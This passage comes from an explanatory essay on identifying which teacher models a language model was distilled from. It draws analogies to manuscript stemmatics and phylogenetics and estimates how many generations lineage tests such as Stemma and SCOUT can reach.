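There is a limit that no cleverer analysis of the same outputs can overcome. Suppose two possible training histories are equally likely beforehand, and let $D$ be the total variation distance between the outputs they lead to. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of observations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An investigator who sees only those outputs can choose the right history with probability at most

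$$\frac{1+D}{2}$$

If $D$ is 0.2, even the best possible method will be right only 60% of the time. Different prompts might make $D$ larger, but if two histories lead to identical behaviour on every prompt, text alone can't distinguish them. An editor has the same problem when a copyist has thoroughly corrected a copy from a second manuscript.

### Families are easier to identify than individuals

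A teacher can also be harder to identify when the candidate list includes its other students. Jang and colleagues examined seven models trained on R1's text. With ten candidates, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven. When they added the other six students, which had also learned to write like R1, to each model's list, SCOUT identified R1 for only one of the seven. The other text-only methods did no better, but DistillDetect, which had the original checkpoints, still identified R1 for six.

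Calibration contributes to this error, because adding a candidate that resembles R1 makes the suspect's resemblance to R1 look less unusual. But it can't be the main cause, because SCOUT did just as badly without it. The more basic reason is that students of one teacher have similar habits, and a student may resemble a sibling more than their teacher. A text-only verdict of "R1" is therefore best read as "R1 or something close to it", much as an editor often knows which family a manuscript belongs to without knowing which member the scribe copied.

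### Looking for the point where the source changes

In the worked manuscript example, copy E had one family's errors in its first part and another family's in its second, so an editor could find where the scribe changed source. The nearest equivalent for language models is a December 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which compared the sentences of distilled reasoning models with those of their teachers.

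Their method labels each sentence of a distilled model's answer by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled model give it. Because models may divide a sentence into different numbers of tokens, the researchers take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

Plotting the labels in order through an answer shows where the text switches between the teacher's patterns and the student's own, much as comparing manuscripts shows where a scribe's errors begin to match a different family of copies.

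The comparison is loose. E's scribe copied from one manuscript at a time, so each error came from a particular book, but a distilled model writes every sentence with the same weights, which both its base and its teacher have shaped. The label identifies whichever earlier model assigns the sentence a higher probability, and that may not be the model the sentence came from.

The method also starts from a known teacher and needs probabilities from all three models. One model that Liu's team studied, LIMO-v2, had learned from several teachers. The team compared it with each teacher separately, over all the answers, and did not try to match individual sentences to teachers. A natural next step would be to score each sentence with every teacher and look for long runs in which the same teacher scores highest. Such runs seem most likely where developers used different teachers for different subjects.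 If the training data mixed the teachers at random, there may be no changes of source to find.

### Why a tree isn't enough

A family tree allows only one path between any two models. Light-R1-7B-DS, one of the twelve descendants, doesn't fit in such a tree because two paths connect it to R1. Its weights come from one of R1's distilled students, and its developers then trained it on more of R1's text.

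```
   Qwen2.5-Math-7B         DeepSeek-R1
              \             /      |
       weights \           / text  |
                \         /        |
             R1-Distill-Qwen-7B    | text
                      |            |
              weights |            |
                      |            |
                     Light-R1-7B-DS
```

R1's influence reaches this model by two paths, and a tree would have to leave one out. Methods such as neighbour-joining can only produce trees, so they would place a mixed model wherever its distances fitted least badly. An accurate record needs a network with one kind of link for inherited weights and another for training text.

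The leading models may form a much denser network. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version and found that R1 was the best-matching teacher. The release dates are consistent with this, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and the final QwQ in March. When they tested R1 as the student, the leading candidates for its teacher included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. R1 also frequently used unusual Unicode characters, a habit associated with o1. If R1 learned from o1 and QwQ learned from R1, o1's influence could have reached QwQ through R1. Comparing only o1 and QwQ couldn't distinguish this from QwQ being trained directly on o1's text.

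The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the evidence varies in quality. The QwQ result has a suitable reference checkpoint and a plausible timeline. For R1, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model, so many differences besides distillation could have affected the scores. GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier checkpoint, so the researchers mainly compared it with GPT-2 XL, which is years older, and they describe the result as highly uncertain. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

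Mixed ancestry also allows far more possibilities than a single teacher does. With ten candidates, there are ten ways to choose one teacher, 1,023 ways to choose one or more, and almost ten million if the order of training matters too. Evidence that easily distinguishes ten possibilities may be far too weak to distinguish millions.

None of the methods described here recovers how much each teacher contributed. The strength of a match is a poor guide because some teachers leave clearer traces than others. When Jang and colleagues trained students on similar amounts of text from three teachers, the true teacher's average lead in uncalibrated distance was 0.26 for Llama 3.3, 0.14 for Qwen3 and 0.06 for GPT-OSS. DistillDetect showed the opposite pattern, confirming the teacher of every Qwen3 and GPT-OSS student but of only one in seven Llama students. A strong match could therefore mean a large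 share of the data, a distinctive teacher or a method that suits that teacher.

The methods also don't recover the order in which teachers influenced a model. After a change of teachers, the most recent one dominates, so a weak trace could come from a minor teacher or from an earlier major one. Where developers have published earlier checkpoints, these could show which it was. Release dates can at least rule out some orders, just as a manuscript can't be the source of an older one.

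Teachers missing from the list of candidates are the hardest to deal with. Abstaining is the right response, but it doesn't show that a model had no teacher. An investigator can list only models that are still available. When Jang's team collected answers to the conversation prompts, their routing service no longer offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Outsiders also can't test a laboratory's unreleased models.

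Philologists infer lost manuscripts from errors that the surviving copies share, and the same reasoning could work for models. If several students with different bases have acquired the same odd habits, and none of the bases or available candidates has them, a missing teacher would be a good explanation. The methods here can't reveal a missing teacher in this way, because they only compare a suspect with models already listed as candidates.

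## How many generations the evidence of descent survives

None of the lineage tests described so far followed a chain for more than a few steps, so we can only estimate by calculation how many generations they would work across. The illustrative calculation below uses plausible guesses for values that nobody has measured together in a real chain.

### A calculation of depth

Suppose an investigator has $n$ probes on which a source model gives distinctive answers. Unrelated models happen to give the same answers on a share $b$ of them. In each generation, a student keeps a share $r$ of the answers its teacher inherited from the source, and on the rest it answers as an unrelated model would. After $k$ generations, the expected agreement with the source is

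$$A_k=b+(1-b)\,r^k$$

If $b$ is 0.25, as it would be if unrelated models guessed among four options, and $r$ is 0.9, then a direct student agrees with the source on 92.5% of the probes and a tenth-generation model agrees on 51%.

Some unrelated models will agree more often than $b$ by luck. If the probes are independent, about 1% of unrelated models will exceed

$$b+2.33\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}$$

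which is about 0.41 for 40 probes. Expected agreement falls below this threshold at about generation 15. The test fades rather than failing suddenly: it finds about 90% of true descendants at generation 10 and only about half at generation 15.

With 400 probes, the threshold drops to 0.30 and the limit moves to about generation 26. Each further generation requires 23% more probes (a factor of $1/r^2$), so generation 30 takes about 1,000 probes and generation 50 about 68,000. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from DNA face the same difficulty. According to *The impact and interplay of long and short branches on phylogenetic information content* (2012), the amount of DNA needed to group four species correctly grows exponentially with the length of the branches leading to them, even if only one of those branches is long.

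The table shows the generation at which expected agreement falls below the threshold.

| Share kept per generation ($r$) | 40 probes, $b=0.25$ | 400 probes, $b=0.25$ | 40 probes, $b=0.6$ | 400 probes, $b=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 51 | 89 | 27 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 26 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The number of generations over which the test works depends more on the share of distinctive answers each generation keeps than on the number of probes. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a fine-tuned copy matched its source on 39 of 40 selected questions, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.97. One pair can't establish a general rate, and no comparable figure exists for students that learn only from text. If such students kept half of the distinctive answers, the test would fail to identify the source by the third generation, and using ten times as many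 probes would extend its reach by only one generation.

### When unrelated models agree more

If drift to common answers raises $b$ to 0.6, the threshold for 40 probes rises to 0.78 and the limit falls to about generation 8. A $b$ of 0.6 is realistic for unselected questions, since it is the average agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Choosing distinctive probes lowers $b$, but a probe that was distinctive two years ago may not be now. An investigator who kept the old threshold of 0.41 after $b$ had risen to 0.6 would classify about 99% of unrelated models as relatives. The investigator therefore has to set the threshold using unrelated models of the same period and ability as the suspected descendant.

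A much higher $b$ would make the test nearly useless. If $b$ were 0.87, the possibly inflated figure that Manrique and colleagues report for legal questions, only a perfect score on 40 probes would be rare enough among unrelated models to count as evidence. Even a direct student with $r=0.9$ would get a perfect score only about 59% of the time.

Models may not be converging in every respect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts on 25 measures. A similarity score of 0 means that two models' answers are as different as randomly paired answers, and 1 means that they are as alike as repeated answers from a single model. Eighteen current models scored 0.905 for overall meaning but only 0.115 for how they opened their answers and 0.101 for how they closed them. Across releases from 2024 to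 2026 in five model families, each model's repeated answers mostly became more alike. The distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed significantly.

This suggests using probes about form as well as content. But Qiu and colleagues also found that these conventions appear during fine-tuning and that preference optimisation then changes some of them, so they may be easy to lose. A feature with $b=0.05$ and $r=0.7$ would reach about generation 7, nearly the same as one with $b=0.6$ and $r=0.9$.

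### Slower decay and overlapping probes

Real chains may not lose the same share of inherited answers at every step. Suppose half of the answers survive each generation with probability 0.82 and the other half with probability 0.98. The first step still loses 10%, but the 40-probe limit moves from generation 15 to generation 43, because most of the answers left after the early generations are the more durable ones. An investigator looking for a distant ancestor should therefore prefer answers that have already survived several rounds of training.

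A slight slowing of the decay barely changes the limit. In the owl chains that Vo and colleagues built, the share of owl answers kept per step rose from 0.86 in the early generations to 0.93 later. Using 0.86 for the first five steps and 0.93 afterwards moves the limit only from 15 to 16 generations. Their internal measure faded much more slowly, and if answers followed the curve fitted to it, the limit would be more than 80,000 generations. Ten generations of data can't support that extrapolation, but the comparison shows how much the limit depends on the shape of the decay.

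Overlapping probes shorten the reach. If every pair of probes has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ probes are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 40 probes are worth about 14, and no number of probes is worth more than 20. The limit falls from generation 15 to 10 for 40 probes, and from 26 to 12 for 400. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing Stemma's probes from 40 to 100 raised its AUC only from 0.968 to 0.970. Overlap may be one reason, though the additional probes were also lower-ranked ones.

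### How often a positive result is right

Suppose an investigator uses Stemma, with its 87.8% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, to search 10,000 candidates, 100 of which are true relatives. The test finds about 88 of the relatives and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others, so a positive result is right about 47% of the time. At the depth where the test finds only half of the relatives, a positive result is right about a third of the time.

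Testing the flagged models again with new probes would probably repeat some of the first test's mistakes, because two models that trained on the same web pages may resemble each other on any set of questions. If every true match and half of the false ones recurred, a second positive result would be right 64% of the time. If the two tests made independent mistakes, it would be right almost 99% of the time.

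Outside evidence can help more. If access logs and release dates narrow the search until one candidate in five is a true relative, a single positive result is right about 96% of the time. The alternative is a stricter threshold, but to be right 95% of the time in the original search, the test would need a false positive rate of about one in 2,000 at the same detection rate. Stemma's benchmark has only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to verify such a rate. The stricter threshold would also lower the 40-probe limit from generation 15 to about 12.

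### What several descendants add

The calculation so far compares one source with one descendant. An investigator who has many descendants can combine them, because each line of descent loses different answers. Mossel, in *Phase transitions in Phylogeny*, analysed this for two-state characters that change with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on each branch of an evolutionary tree. If every ancestor has at least two lines of descent, the tree is balanced, and

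$$2(1-2\varepsilon)^2>1$$

then the number of characters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of species. When the left side is below 1, some trees need far more. In the terms used here, $r=1-2\varepsilon$, so the dividing line is at about $r=0.71$. Above it, branching makes up for the loss at each step. *On the inference of large phylogenies with long branches* (2010) finds a similar threshold for some other models of change. A single chain gets no such help.

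Even with several descendants, old splits that happened close together are hard to put in order. Fischer and Steel (2008), in *Sequence length bounds for resolving a deep phylogenetic divergence*, consider four species in two pairs, where the branch connecting the pairs is short and the four outer branches are each $p$ times as long. The number of characters any method needs grows at least as fast as $p^2$. For $p=10$ and 95% accuracy, their bound is 43 characters, while the standard parsimony method needs up to about 12,000 even when the characters change at the best possible rate. At that slow rate, only about one character in 40 changes on the short branch. If the same change never happens twice independently, the number needed grows only in proportion to $p$. Rare, persistent errors are therefore the best evidence of distant ancestry in biology too.

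### Simulations of lost manuscripts

All of this assumes that enough descendants survive to compare, which was seldom true of manuscripts. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) simulated the transmission of Old French tales, such as those about Charlemagne and King Arthur. At each step, every manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 simulated years, but losses continued for another 250.

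At the rates that best matched the real traditions, scribes copied each manuscript about twice in its lifetime. About 1% of the manuscripts survived, and 40% to 50% of the works survived in at least one copy. The archetype, or latest common ancestor of the survivors, was typically two generations below the author's original.

A program then drew the stemma that a perfect editor would infer. It removed lost manuscripts with no surviving descendants, then those with only one line of descent leading to survivors, because no comparison of the survivors could reveal them. Between 60% and 64% of the resulting trees had two branches at the top. No editor had influenced them, so chance alone can produce most of the excess of two-branched trees that made Bédier suspicious.

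Camps and colleagues go too far when they say that they have solved Bédier's paradox. Two-branched trees make up 77% of real stemmata, with an uncertainty range of 65% to 86%, which leaves room for some bias among editors. The researchers also used this share to fit their model, so the rough match between real and simulated stemmata isn't an independent test. And real stemmata are more lopsided than the simulated ones, so the model leaves out something about how texts spread. Still, a two-way split at the top of a tree of surviving models would be poor evidence that their common source had only two students.

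### Missing models

Popular open base models usually remain available, so an investigator can often compare a parent model directly with its child. In real stemmata, by contrast, only about 2% of the links join two surviving manuscripts. Closed models are more like manuscripts, because companies withdraw old versions and never release many others.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the documented ancestry of 15 model families, including the datasets, websites and benchmarks behind them. Some ancestors were nine links away, and 14 of the 15 maps contained links from unnamed sources. For example, Apple's on-device model learned from a teacher model that Apple didn't identify.

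A single generation can span several links in these maps, because many links connect one dataset to another. OLMo 3's developers avoided using Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But OLMo 3 trained on prompts from a collection that had taken some of them from a second collection, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Those links make up only one generation, from Llama 3.1 to OLMo 3. Llama's text was presumably a small part of the training data, so well under 90% of its distinctive answers would have passed on.

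Hong and colleagues also describe an accidental case. An early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that originated with Claude 3, because its web-scraped training data contained Claude 3's outputs. Anthropic could recognise the source, but if Claude 3 had disappeared and left no record, the falsehoods would have looked as if they originated with Claude 4.

Quirks that several student models share can point to a missing teacher, but if only one student survives, there is no way to tell which of its quirks came from the teacher. A missing model in an unbranched chain is just as hard to detect, because two training steps that each preserve 90% of the answers look like one step that preserves 81%. The first and last models can still be recognisably related, but the number of models between them is unknown.

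Different relationships can also produce the same overall agreement. If each step adds as many distinctive answers as it removes, two students of a lost teacher have the same expected agreement as a model and its grandparent, about 0.86 with $b=0.25$ and $r=0.9$. Real siblings may be even closer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that fine-tuned models on Hugging Face shared more attributes with their siblings than simple inheritance from a parent would predict. An investigator who assumes the most similar surviving model is the parent could therefore easily pick a sibling.

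Agreement can't show which of two models is the parent either, because it stays the same when the models are swapped. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers this from the probabilities that models give to examples of their training tasks. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises these probabilities, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. The most likely parent is the model that the child improves on in exactly one task.

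In a test on 25 family trees of seven or nine models, the main method found the right parent for 74% of models when given the actual training examples. With new examples of the same tasks, it found 56%, compared with about 17% or less for random guessing. The new examples still revealed a model's own training task in 25 of 32 cases, but an ancestor's in only 11 of 24, no better than a coin toss. Without the original examples, evidence of which model descended from which can disappear within a generation or two, long before the models stop resembling each other.

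Ogawa and colleagues assume that no model in the tree is missing. A missing parent might be detectable, because its child should have improved on two tasks relative to the grandparent. But a direct child of the grandparent that trained on both tasks could show the same improvement. Records of training dates or intermediate checkpoints could distinguish the two cases.

These tests can still be used after a model is withdrawn if someone has recorded its answers beforehand. Stemma needs the source's probabilities only to choose its 40 questions, and afterwards it needs just those questions and the source's recorded answers. SCOUT compares written responses, so an archive of a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would be enough to test it as a possible source. Outsiders can't make such a record for an unreleased model, so its owner would have to agree to deposit one.
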